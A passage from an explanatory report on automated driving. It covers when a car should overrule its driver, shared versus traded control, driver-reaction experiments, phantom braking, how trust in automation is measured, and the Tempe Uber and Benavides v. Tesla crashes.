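Cancelling helps only in the first row, where the car makes many mistakes and the driver is fairly good at recognising them. In the second row she has too little time to tell true interventions from false ones. In the third there are few false interventions to cancel, and her own mistakes do more harm. Pedal error is a more extreme case, because w would be close to 1 if pressing harder cancelled the intervention.

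The comparison changes if some drivers switch hard protection off. In the third row, if one driver in ten did so and everyone kept the soft version on, the average benefit of the hard version would drop to 63.9, slightly below that of the soft one. This concern is realistic, because Inagaki and Sheridan describe simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to let the car block a lane change. The computer in those experiments never made a mistake, so false alarms cannot explain the reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest letting the machine take authority on its own initiative and letting the driver take it back.

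### Taking turns or steering together

The driver and the car can steer together instead of taking turns. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate whether they should. In traded control, the human and the automation do the same task at different times, as when a driver hands over to a lane-centring system and later takes the wheel back. In shared control, they do it at the same time. The debate concerns haptic shared control, in which the driver feels guiding forces through the wheel or pedal and can follow or resist them.

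David Abbink defends sharing control for as long as the driver remains responsible. His best argument is that a driver who keeps steering is ready when the automation fails, whereas one who only supervises may have lost track of the road. He cites a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, but those who had handed it over all left the road. Sharing control through forces on the wheel also lets a driver correct the car without switching the automation off.

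Joost de Winter replies that keeping the human involved also keeps human error. He draws on a simulator study of emergency steering around a pedestrian by Bhardwaj and colleagues, and supposes that the automation steers correctly in 99 per cent of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1 per cent. He calculates the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies as follows:

| Who steers | Collisions |
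|---|---|
| Automation alone, with the steering wheel disconnected | 10 |
| Driver and automation, with strong guiding forces | 55 |
| Driver and automation, with weak guiding forces | 228 |

De Winter assumes the 99 per cent figure, although he maintains that automation alone would still do better if it were 75 per cent. A more serious limitation is that all 1,000 cases are real emergencies, which means he has set q to 1 in the rule above. The figures therefore leave out the times when the system would swerve to avoid a pedestrian who was not there, and those are the cases in which a driver would want to resist.

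De Winter also doubts that sharing control does much for ordinary driving. In one simulator study, guiding forces on the steering wheel reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but drivers also went faster, at 113 km/h compared with 106. The forces can also conflict with the driver's intentions, as when the wheel resists a lane change because the software is steering to stay in the lane.

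Sebastiaan Petermeijer looks for common ground in how complex the surroundings are and how much time the driver has to take over. He favours traded control on simple, structured roads, where the car can warn the driver well in advance or bring itself to safety. He favours shared control in moderately complex surroundings, where the automation may fail suddenly and the driver must correct it at once. In the most complex traffic, the driver may have to drive unaided. He presents this as a hypothesis and notes that there is little evidence that drivers with their hands on the wheel also pay attention to the road.

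The two sides disagree less about emergency braking. Abbink accepts that it can save lives and excludes it from the debate, because it acts only when a human could no longer respond. De Winter complains that this removes the best counterexample to Abbink's view. Petermeijer explains why emergency braking is a special case: the car can detect an imminent crash fairly easily, braking hard is usually the right response, and doing nothing guarantees a bad outcome. Abbink also accepts traded control once a manufacturer takes responsibility for the automation's driving. He still ties authority to responsibility, but he doesn't require the responsible party to be the driver.

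### Three hard cases

Suppose first that a driver is trying to escape an attacker. If he is behind her and the road ahead is clear, the car is unlikely to brake. Speed assistance might cut the power at the speed limit, but she can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. If he is standing in front of the bonnet, the sensors correctly detect a person and the car may not move. It cannot detect that she is acting deliberately to save her life. For the rule to work here, q has to be the probability that her action is a mistake, not the probability that something is in the way.

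This is the best case for human authority, because the driver has decisive information that the car lacks. It is still a weak reason to let a floored accelerator cancel pedal-error control, since people who confuse the pedals also floor the accelerator and are probably far more common. A separate, deliberate action could distinguish the two cases, though a terrified driver would have to remember it. A designer who chooses a hard block accepts that it will sometimes fail someone like her.

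A driver who has fainted presents the opposite problem. She cannot cope alone, so h is zero, and she has no current wish for the car to override. If she would want the car to stop, both conditions that France and Germany set in 2010 are met. Shared control is of little use because she cannot respond to the forces on the wheel. The main risk is that the car mistakes a motionless but conscious driver for an unconscious one, and a warning followed by a slow stop gives a conscious driver time to correct the error. Soft protection works well here if only a deliberate movement can cancel the stop, so the car must distinguish such a movement from the weight of her body on the wheel or pedal.

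The third case is a robotaxi passenger who wants to stop on a motorway. She is not driving, so the argument that responsible drivers must be in command does not apply to her. Under Article 34bis of the Convention, the requirement to have a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while an automated driving system that meets domestic rules is in use. The explanatory memorandum in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) states that the article does not cover systems that only influence a human's driving, and that no country has to admit driverless cars because another one does. The article took effect on 14 July 2022, according to the Dutch government's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention* (2021). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations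 for fully automated driving systems in June 2026.

The passenger still has a claim to end her journey, but not to choose the manoeuvre. If she has only changed her mind, the car should continue to the next safe place, because stopping in a fast lane would endanger her and the people behind. If she smells smoke, her request is evidence of a danger that the sensors may have missed, and the hard shoulder may be safer than the next exit. Because the two requests call for different responses, she needs a way to report an emergency, and the car must be able to act on it quickly.

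### What an explanation could add

An explanation can help a driver decide whether to cancel an intervention, if she has time to use it. For example, if the wheel stiffens during a lane change and she gets a message that a car is approaching from behind, she can check the mirror. Suppose that, in the first row of the earlier table, such messages raised the share of false interventions she cancels from 60 to 80 per cent and lowered the share of true ones she cancels from 10 to 5 per cent. The net benefit would rise from 56.8 to 64.4.

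A message that only makes the car sound convincing could have the opposite effect. If it led her to cancel 20 per cent of the false interventions and 2 per cent of the true ones, the benefit would fall to 54.6, lower than with no explanation. She would cancel fewer true interventions, but she would also let many more false ones stand.

During emergency braking, the driver has no time to consider an explanation. One given beforehand can still help her decide whether to buy or use the system, if it covers when the car will overrule her and how she can cancel. One given afterwards can help her challenge an intervention or report a fault. But explaining one intervention cannot show that the car should have been allowed to make it. That depends on how often the system is right, how often drivers would have managed without it and how much harm its mistakes do, none of which can be learned from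 a single braking event. Someone also has to decide how many false interventions are acceptable for each crash prevented, and that choice affects people outside the car who will never see the explanation.

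## How do people react when the car overrules them?

The calculations above used invented probabilities for how often a driver would cancel an intervention. Experiments with real drivers give a better idea of how people react, and show that it depends a lot on whether they were driving when the car acted.

### Overruled at the wheel

In *Designing a Guardian Angel* (2018), Maurer, Erbach and colleagues had 24 people drive two routes in a simulator at Bosch, the German car-parts maker. The car overruled each driver once per route. The experimenters had told the drivers that the system could intervene in hazardous situations, but not when.

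On one route, a police car crossed at high speed just as the driver pulled away from a stop line, and the simulated car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. On the other route, the car overrode the driver for convenience. The experimenters asked the driver to photograph the scenery and text a friend so that she would miss a sign telling her to turn left. At the last possible moment, the car braked hard and made the turn for her. On each route, half the drivers heard beeps during the override and half heard a voice explaining it.

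Hardly anyone reacted visibly to the safety override. Some drivers who heard the beeps said "oh" or "oops", and most kept pressing the accelerator throughout the manoeuvre. The drivers who heard the voice behaved much the same, except that some lifted their foot as soon as it started.

The drivers were probably not resisting the car when they kept a foot on the accelerator, since they had just pulled away and had little time to release it. But a car that treated any pressure on the accelerator as a wish to cancel the intervention would have carried on towards the police car. So w, the chance that a driver cancels a useful intervention, depends on which action counts as cancelling.

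During the convenience override, drivers in both groups resisted by steering the other way, braking or accelerating, because they meant to drive straight on and saw no danger that would explain the sudden turn. The voice explanation didn't prevent this, but it changed how they reacted afterwards. Drivers who had heard only beeps looked confused or frightened, while those who had heard the explanation smiled or laughed. Eight of the twelve who heard beeps on this route disliked them because they couldn't tell from them what the car was doing. Only two of the twelve who heard the voice were unhappy with it.

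An explanation could also fail to convince. After the safety override, one driver who thought he had the situation under control told the car, "don't talk nonsense! You're lying!" Others didn't know when the override had ended. The drivers who had lifted their foot when the voice began waited longer than the rest before driving on, and one asked, "may I now drive again?" On a real road, that hesitation could leave a car stopped in a junction.

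### Wanting a rescue and giving up control

Afterwards, 23 of the 24 participants said they would like the safety function in their own car. The other participant believed he could have managed, and said the beeping made him feel he had done something wrong. Opinions of the convenience function were mixed. One person who often got lost liked it, while another feared losing driving skills by relying on it.

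In a final questionnaire, however, only eight participants were willing to hand over control in critical situations. Ten said it would depend on the situation, and six wanted to drive without automation. Maurer and colleagues take this as a sign that people have inconsistent ideas about their role in an automated car.

The difference may have as much to do with the questions. The first question was about a function that had just worked perfectly for a few seconds. The second was an open question about what makes a system trustworthy and whether trust in technology differs from trust in people. The researchers sorted the written answers to it into groups. A driver can, without contradiction, want the car to save her from a police car she hasn't seen and still refuse to give up control in critical situations generally.

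The participants' approval also depended on the car being right. Fourteen said they would stop using such technology if it behaved erratically, two said they would use it again, and eight gave no clear answer. All but one wanted a warning before the car took control, but a warning may be impossible when the danger appears as the driver pulls away.

The study had only 24 participants, recruited from Bosch and a nearby university. Twenty were under 40, and all but one rated their affinity for technology as high or very high. Their enthusiasm is therefore a poor guide to how many drivers in general would want the function.

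The study also found no significant difference in workload between the voice and the beeps. On the convenience route, drivers who heard the voice rated their workload at 52.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 58.3 for those who heard beeps. With only 12 people in each group and widely scattered scores, a difference smaller than about 19 points would not have been statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

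### An evasive manoeuvre while the system drives

At SAE Level 3, the person isn't driving, so a sudden manoeuvre by the car doesn't override anything she is doing. *Do you trust me?* (2023), a study by researchers at Virginia Tech and Ford, tested how people respond to such a manoeuvre. A researcher in the back seat simulated the automation, using a second steering wheel and pedals.

The 36 participants, aged 30 to 75, first spent about two hours on public roads, switching between manual driving, simulated Level 2 and simulated Level 3. The researchers told them that at Level 3 they could take their eyes off the road, hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. The car then moved to a test track, where it followed another vehicle at 72 km/h towards a cardboard box. One vehicle braked and the other swerved, so the box came into view.

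The rear-seat driver acted about 78 metres from the box, braking or steering at roughly 3 m/s². A car travelling at 72 km/h and braking at that rate stops in 67 metres, which leaves about 11 metres to spare. The manoeuvre was sudden, but about a third as hard as the emergency braking described earlier.

Of the 34 people whose video recordings were usable, only two intervened, one during the braking and one during the swerve. Both pressed the brake pedal two to three seconds after the manoeuvre began. Eleven people, including these two, reached for the steering wheel or a pedal. Twelve of the 34 had been looking away from the road just before the manoeuvre, and none of them intervened.

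The researchers conclude that most participants trusted the system after a couple of hours. But they observed reliance and didn't ask the participants about trust. A person who does nothing may trust the car, or she may be surprised or unsure what to do. The participants also knew that someone in the back seat could take control, so their calm may have come partly from trust in that person.

Both interventions were safe. The first driver steered around the box instead of stopping in front of it, perhaps copying the vehicle ahead. The second driver waited for the lane change to finish before steering. Two cases are too few to tell much about how safely other drivers would intervene, or how often. Two interventions among 34 people are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 20 per cent.

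### Taking over in a critical situation

Drivers who take over in a critical situation may make it worse. In a simulator study by Roche and colleagues (2020), *What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control in critical brake situations?*, 42 attentive participants faced nine situations in which the vehicle ahead braked. They took over quickly, but braked much harder than the automation would have and changed lanes when they didn't need to. Braking that hard can cause a collision with a car behind, and changing lanes can cause one with an overtaking car.

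Roche, Becker and Thüring (2022) followed this with a study of lane changes. A sound prompted 60 people to take over while the automation was steering around obstacles. Again they responded fast, but they steered and braked more than necessary, which raised the risk of leaving the lane or crashing.

According to *Do you trust me?*, both experiments required people to take over, whereas the drivers in Virginia could choose. The Roche studies therefore show how people perform once they have control in a critical situation, but not how many would choose to take it. A driver who takes over on instruction may also act differently from one who sees a reason to.

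Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring (2022), in *Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving*, let drivers choose whether to take over. They ran two simulator studies with a total of 100 participants and varied their trust by first giving them either more reliable or less reliable automation. The car then braked hard close behind another vehicle. People were more likely to take over when they trusted the automation less and when the gap was shorter.

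*Do you trust me?* reports that drivers in those experiments intervened between 15.7 and 25.5 per cent of the time. The gaps ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 seconds, and even the longest is less than 9 metres at 100 km/h. The box in Virginia was almost four seconds away. This difference in danger could explain much of the difference in how often people intervened, although one set of experiments used a simulator and the other a real car.

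*Do you trust me?* also cites a simulator study by Karakaya and Bengler in which more than half the drivers intervened in "minimal risk manoeuvres", which bring an automated car to a safe state when it cannot continue normally. Such a manoeuvre ends with either the driver in control or the car stopped, so drivers who take over may be doing what its designers hoped, which makes this higher figure less worrying.

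### When the car brakes for nothing

The car was right every time in the Bosch and Virginia experiments. On real roads, automated cars sometimes brake needlessly, which drivers call phantom braking. The sensors may detect an object that isn't there, or the software may misinterpret a real one.

Drivers described both kinds of misjudgment to the British consumer organisation Which? in *‘Dangerous’, ‘annoying’ and ‘absolutely hopeless’*. A Kia owner reported that the car braked on tight bends if there was a pedestrian on the outer pavement. The pedestrian was real, but the software may have assumed the car would go straight on. Another driver said that a hired Cupra braked from 110 to 40 km/h on a motorway because it picked up a side road's speed limit. The drivers may have misdiagnosed the causes.

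The US safety regulator, NHTSA, spent four years investigating phantom braking in Teslas. Owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y vehicles complained that their cars suddenly lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speeds with no vehicle in front. NHTSA found that emergency braking wasn't responsible, according to CarComplaints' *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). The cars had slowed while using cruise control or Tesla's more advanced assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The drivers were supervising automation that already controlled their speed, so in most cases the car wasn't overriding a pedal they were pressing.

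Complaints increased after Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and relied on cameras alone. But they also increased after Tesla announced a recall over phantom braking that year, so publicity may account for some of the rise.

NHTSA had about 300 complaints when it opened its investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles in February 2022. By May, NHTSA knew of more than 750 incidents, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. Tesla updated the software early that year. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the case closed, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). NHTSA ended the investigation on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

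Nineteen reports among 695,000 cars is about one for every 37,000 cars in a year. False braking is probably more common than that, since most drivers who experience a brief slowdown probably never report it to a regulator. Some may get used to it or stop using cruise control. The steep fall in reports suggests that the updates helped, though it can't show by how much.

False braking can also injure people without a collision. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch investigation based on US workplace-safety records. Sudden stops and other mistakes by the cars injured dozens of Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2025, causing sprains and whiplash, among other injuries. The most common cause was abrupt braking, often for debris that wasn't there. These injuries count towards F, the harm from a false intervention in the earlier rule.

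A robotaxi passenger has no good way to correct a car that brakes for nothing. Tesla's Cybercab has a Stop button and an on-screen Pull Over option, and Zoox has a button that calls a support worker. These controls help her end the ride, but none lets her tell the car to keep going.

### Switching it off

Drivers who are tired of false interventions can often switch the system off. In a representative Which? survey of 1,584 drivers, apparently from 2025, about half said they turned off at least one assistance feature. That figure doesn't distinguish drivers who silence the speed warning from those who disable emergency braking. It is also self-reported, and records from the cars would be better evidence of what drivers switched off and how often.

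Which? separately received hundreds of emails about driver assistance, most of them critical. Lane assistance attracted the most complaints. One Hyundai owner said the car tried to change direction with some force on roundabouts where lane markings crossed. People with a grievance are more likely to write in, so the emails can show what goes wrong but not how often.

Many people still want these systems. In *2025 Interests in Semi-Autonomous Features* (2025), a survey by the American motoring organisation AAA, 64 per cent of US drivers said they would definitely or probably want automatic emergency braking on their next vehicle, and 59 per cent said the same of lane keeping assistance. This is compatible with the British survey, because someone may want a car that prevents a crash and still turn off a feature that keeps tugging at the wheel.

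In one of the earlier examples, soft protection was the better design if at least one driver in ten switched hard protection off. The British figure makes it plausible that this many drivers would switch off the more irritating features, though not necessarily emergency braking.

Most research on people's experience with driver assistance has focused on new-car owners (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026), although used cars make up most US sales. Someone who buys a used car or borrows a car may not find out that it can overrule them until it does.

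### What changes when the system is driving

When a car overrides its driver, she is usually already carrying out a plan for the next few seconds. If she is accelerating when the car brakes and she doesn't react, her foot keeps pressing the accelerator. At Level 3, where the car is already driving, not reacting lets it complete its manoeuvre. The same startled person can therefore seem to resist the first car and trust the second.

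None of these experiments tested the same people on the same manoeuvre in both conditions. The Bosch drivers who fought the unexpected turn had been using a phone in a simulator, while the Virginia participants were older, in a real car and facing an obstacle they could see. These differences may partly explain why the two groups reacted differently.

Still, the two situations call for different ways to cancel. When the car overrides a driver, leaving her foot on the accelerator shouldn't be enough to cancel the intervention. The car also has to make clear when she can drive again. It doesn't need to do this after a Level 3 manoeuvre if the system continues driving.

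At Level 3, the greater danger is that the driver cancels a good manoeuvre out of fright. Both people who intervened in Virginia used the brake pedal rather than the cancel button, probably because the training had emphasised the brake. If braking cancels the automation, a driver who brakes during a swerve also takes over the steering, perhaps while the car is between two lanes. A car that treated the first press only as a request to slow down could keep steering until the driver had taken hold of the wheel.

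## How is trust in a car measured, and how does it go wrong on the road?

The researchers in Virginia took most drivers' inaction as a sign of trust. Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers estimate it from questionnaires, the rides people say they would accept, and what drivers' eyes, hands and bodies do. All of these also depend on things other than trust.

### Questionnaires and willingness to ride

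The best-known questionnaire is the Jian scale, which Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. People rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree with 12 statements about an automated system. Five statements express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, and seven express trust, for example that it is reliable. Researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12.

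The scale is easy to use and helps researchers compare studies, but none of its statements refers to a particular situation. A driver who trusts her car on the motorway but not in roadworks has to give one answer for both. She also usually fills in the form after the drive, when she already knows how it went.

Surveys of the general public more often ask whether people would ride in a self-driving car. This question is closer to a real decision, but the answer also depends on the price, whether people enjoy driving and what other transport they have. People who have never ridden in such a car are guessing how they would behave.

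Some of the variation in trust comes from differences between people. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025) used machine learning to predict young adults' trust in automated vehicles from their psychological and social traits, their driving, and their views of the risks and benefits. To the extent that trust depends on personality, it would stay the same if the car's braking got better or worse.

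### Eyes, hands and heartbeats

A driver who trusts the automation has less reason to check on it, so researchers measure trust by how often and how long she looks away from the road. Cameras can record this throughout a drive without interrupting her. But she may look away because she is bored, or watch the road without being ready to act. In manual driving, a driver's gaze guides her hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that this link breaks down when the car steers. It describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which automatic steering led drivers to look further ahead more often, but they drove less steadily after taking back the wheel.

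Researchers also measure trust by how long a driver takes to resume control. A late takeover may mean that she expected the car to cope, or that her hands were in her lap. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people in a simulator used a system that reached its limit in a bend, and all of them ended up in the oncoming lane. The time they needed to move their hands to the wheel contributed to steering reaction times of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. Even a driver who completely distrusted the car would need time for that movement.

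Takeover times also vary too much to be a simple measure of trust. Banks, Shaw and Large's *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* reviews studies of partial automation in which drivers took 1.2 to 15 seconds to respond to emergencies. When there was no urgency, they took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, depending partly on what else they were doing.

Researchers also record skin conductance (which rises with sweating), heart rate and pupil size, which can all show that a driver is tense. But a driver can be tense about the traffic and still trust the car. The signals are also weak. In one trial of driver assistance on real roads, skin conductance responded most clearly to risky events, but it stood out from its normal level in fewer than half of them. Heart rate and pupil size rose only when the car braked hard or corrected a lane departure.

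### Why a higher score may not mean better calibration

Even a perfect measure of trust could not show on its own whether the trust was deserved. Suppose two drivers estimate how many times out of 100 their car's lane-centring system will get round a sharp bend without help. The true figures, invented for this example, are 98 on a dry road and 50 in heavy rain. The drivers give the same answers at first, but different ones after a month with the car.

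| | Dry road | Heavy rain | Average | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual successes | 98 | 50 | 74 | |
| Both drivers at first | 70 | 50 | 60 | 14 |
| First driver after a month | 95 | 55 | 75 | 4 |
| Second driver after a month | 75 | 75 | 75 | 24 |

Both drivers' average trust has risen from 60 to 75, almost exactly the car's true average. The first driver has learned that the system works well on dry roads and badly in rain. The second now trusts it equally in both, so she expects it to fail in one wet bend out of four when it fails in two. Her calibration has worsened, but a study that reported only averages would show the same improvement in both drivers.

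To tell the two apart, a researcher has to ask each driver a question about trust whose answer can be compared with the car's success rate in the same situation. A score of 5 out of 7 on the Jian scale does not correspond to any number of bends the car takes successfully.

The researcher also has to know the success rate, which is hard to estimate when failures are rare. Banks and colleagues cite a calculation by Smith that automated vehicles would have to drive 725,000 miles without a crash to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that they crash less often than human drivers. For fatal crashes, the distance would be 300 million miles. An experiment can avoid this problem by creating a situation the car is certain to mishandle and recording who steps in.

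### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that created such a situation on a Swedish test track. The 106 participants, all Volvo employees, each supervised a car that followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The supervised car drove almost faultlessly for half an hour. Then the vehicle in front swerved around an obstacle, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car, and the participant had about three seconds to avoid hitting it.

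In the first of three experiments, the researchers told 30 people to supervise an automated car but gave them little information about its limits. Eleven looked away from the road, or closed their eyes, for more than eight seconds at a time. One person was asleep when an obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, so nobody hit the obstacle.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake or give any warning. The researchers tried to prevent overtrust. Sixteen people read a two-page manual about the driver's responsibility and the car's limits. The other 60 had half an hour of training with videos, which explained that the car would not detect some obstacles. Everyone received reminders if they looked away too much, and half of the trained group had to keep their hands on the wheel.

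| Preparation | Hands-on rule | Hit the bag | Hit the inflatable car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | 5 of 16 | Not tested |
| Training | No | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Yes | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) crashed. Seven of the nine who crashed under the hands-on rule were holding the wheel in the last 15 seconds. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but did not make all of them realise that they had to steer.

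*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) examined the videos of the same 76 drivers more closely, so its results are not an independent replication. It found that all but one driver watched the road continuously for the last two seconds, but that the drivers who crashed had looked away more than the others earlier in the approach.

After the event, the researchers also asked each driver how much they had trusted the car to handle it. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, more than seven seconds before they reached the obstacle. But the typical low-trust driver started to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70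 km/h. The high-trust drivers had noticed that something was wrong, but probably waited longer for the car to deal with it.

Some drivers told the researchers that they had trusted the car because it had driven well until then. Half an hour of good lane keeping seems to have influenced them more than the training, even though lane keeping is no evidence that a car can detect a rubbish bag. This is the lack of resolution described earlier.

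The link between trust and crashing is limited evidence that trust causes crashes. Drivers rated their trust afterwards, and Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome may have influenced the ratings. A driver who had steered around the bag could easily conclude that she had never trusted the car to do it. Twenty-five people who reported high trust still avoided the obstacle, so high trust alone was not enough to cause a crash.

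The experiment was also too small to rule out that holding the wheel makes a difference. Among the trained drivers, nine of 30 crashed with the hands-on rule and seven of 30 without it, so the rule could plausibly have lowered the crash rate by 15 percentage points or raised it by nearly 30. Holding the wheel might help more in other emergencies, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

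The 28 per cent figure comes from a test track with soft obstacles and no other traffic, and some drivers said they had assumed a collision would not be dangerous. The rate could be quite different on a real road. Still, many driver-assistance systems check that a driver is watching the road or holding the wheel, and some of these drivers would have passed both checks until they crashed. In later Swedish research, a car with an automated driving system prompted drivers to take over before the same event, and none of them crashed.

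### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not decide legal liability, published its report in 2019.

The investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At the car's speed of roughly 70 km/h, hard braking would have stopped it in a little over two seconds. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to consider that pedestrians might cross the road away from a crossing.

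When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed hard braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to stop the car braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. In terms of the earlier rule for intervening, Uber had reduced false interventions by giving up most of the time in which a true one could work, and it relied on the employee to make up for this.

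The employee had been watching television on her phone, according to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. No one had measured what she expected of the car. The NTSB inferred from her behaviour that she had become complacent, as people often do when automation has worked well for a long time. She may have overtrusted the car, believing it would stop for pedestrians, or she may have known that it could fail and looked at her phone anyway.

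The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### The Tesla crash behind Benavides v. Tesla

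The Tempe crash involved a trained employee and an experimental car, whereas the crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 involved a customer using driver assistance that Tesla sold as "Autopilot". George McGee was driving home in a Model S when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

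McGee had switched on Autopilot, whose cruise control was holding the car to 45 mph. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that data from the car showed he then pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph. He said the car gave him no warning before the crash. Pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control, but the two sides disputed which parts of Autopilot were still working afterward, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on the CarComplaints website.

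McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. If so, he overtrusted it by thinking the car would still brake for an obstacle after he had taken control of its speed. His testimony has the same weakness as the trust ratings from the test track, because he gave it after the event. He also had a reason to put some of the blame on the car, because the victims had sued him separately. Fortune (2025) reports that they settled.

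Tesla told NPR that the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot and that McGee had caused it by looking for his phone while "speeding and overriding the car's system", according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom decided that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she referred to what he had expected of Autopilot. She also allowed the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers, partly because information about the risks may have been hard to find in the manual on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation.

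In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*), which would be about $128 million on the sums above. The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still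 urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The plaintiffs' argument partly concerns purpose, one of the three grounds of trust. A driver who hears the name "Autopilot" may reasonably think the system is meant to drive on its own. Banks and colleagues raise the same concern about an earlier fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. The car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey, despite the car's instructions to keep them there. The federal safety regulator attributed the crash to human error.

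A verdict divides legal fault but doesn't measure how much overtrust contributed to a crash. Without automation, McGee might still have crashed because he was looking at the floor, or he might have left the phone where it was. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that people assigning blame should consider how able the driver was to respond, since long periods of supervision make it harder to take over quickly. That argument fits the drivers on the test track, who were watching the road and still reacted too late, better than it fits McGee and the Uber employee, who were not watching.

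### Distrust after a failure

Too little trust rarely causes a crash that anyone investigates, but it can lead drivers to stop using a system. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla driver said the car had suddenly braked from about 80 to 40 mph on a clear motorway. The driver then stopped using the automation for about a month. That may have been a sensible response to a dangerous fault or an overreaction to a rare one, and the driver had no way of knowing which.

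People can also regain trust quickly. Kraus and colleagues measured trust repeatedly during simulated drives and found that a malfunction lowered it only temporarily. The Swedish drivers who had read the manual saw their car drift into the next lane about 15 minutes before it reached the rubbish bag, but seeing it fail at one task did not prepare all of them for it to fail at another. Six of the 16 did not correct the drift, and five later hit the bag.

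Publicised failures can affect trust among people who have never used the technology. In AAA surveys, the share of US drivers who said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in spring 2018, just after the Tempe crash. A fatal Tesla crash in California had also been in the news, so the rise cannot be attributed to Tempe alone. Much of what the NTSB later found about Tempe concerned Uber's own software and supervision, and so was little evidence about other companies' cars. A general question about "self-driving" vehicles cannot show whether respondents distinguished between Uber's cars and others.

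In early 2025, 61 per cent of US drivers still told AAA they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13 per cent said they would trust one. Whether this fear is distrust or reasonable caution depends on how safe the particular service is. Most of these drivers have probably never tried one.

A good ride in a robotaxi might make people less afraid, but comparing riders with everyone else is a poor way to tell, because people who choose to ride were probably less afraid to begin with. Asking the same people before and after a ride would be a fairer test. Even if their fear fell, a smooth trip is poor evidence about rare dangers.

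## How can the reasons for a driving decision be extracted?

A passenger could learn more from knowing why a car acted as it did than from a smooth trip. How easy it is to find out why depends on the design of the driving software and on what the person asking wants to know.

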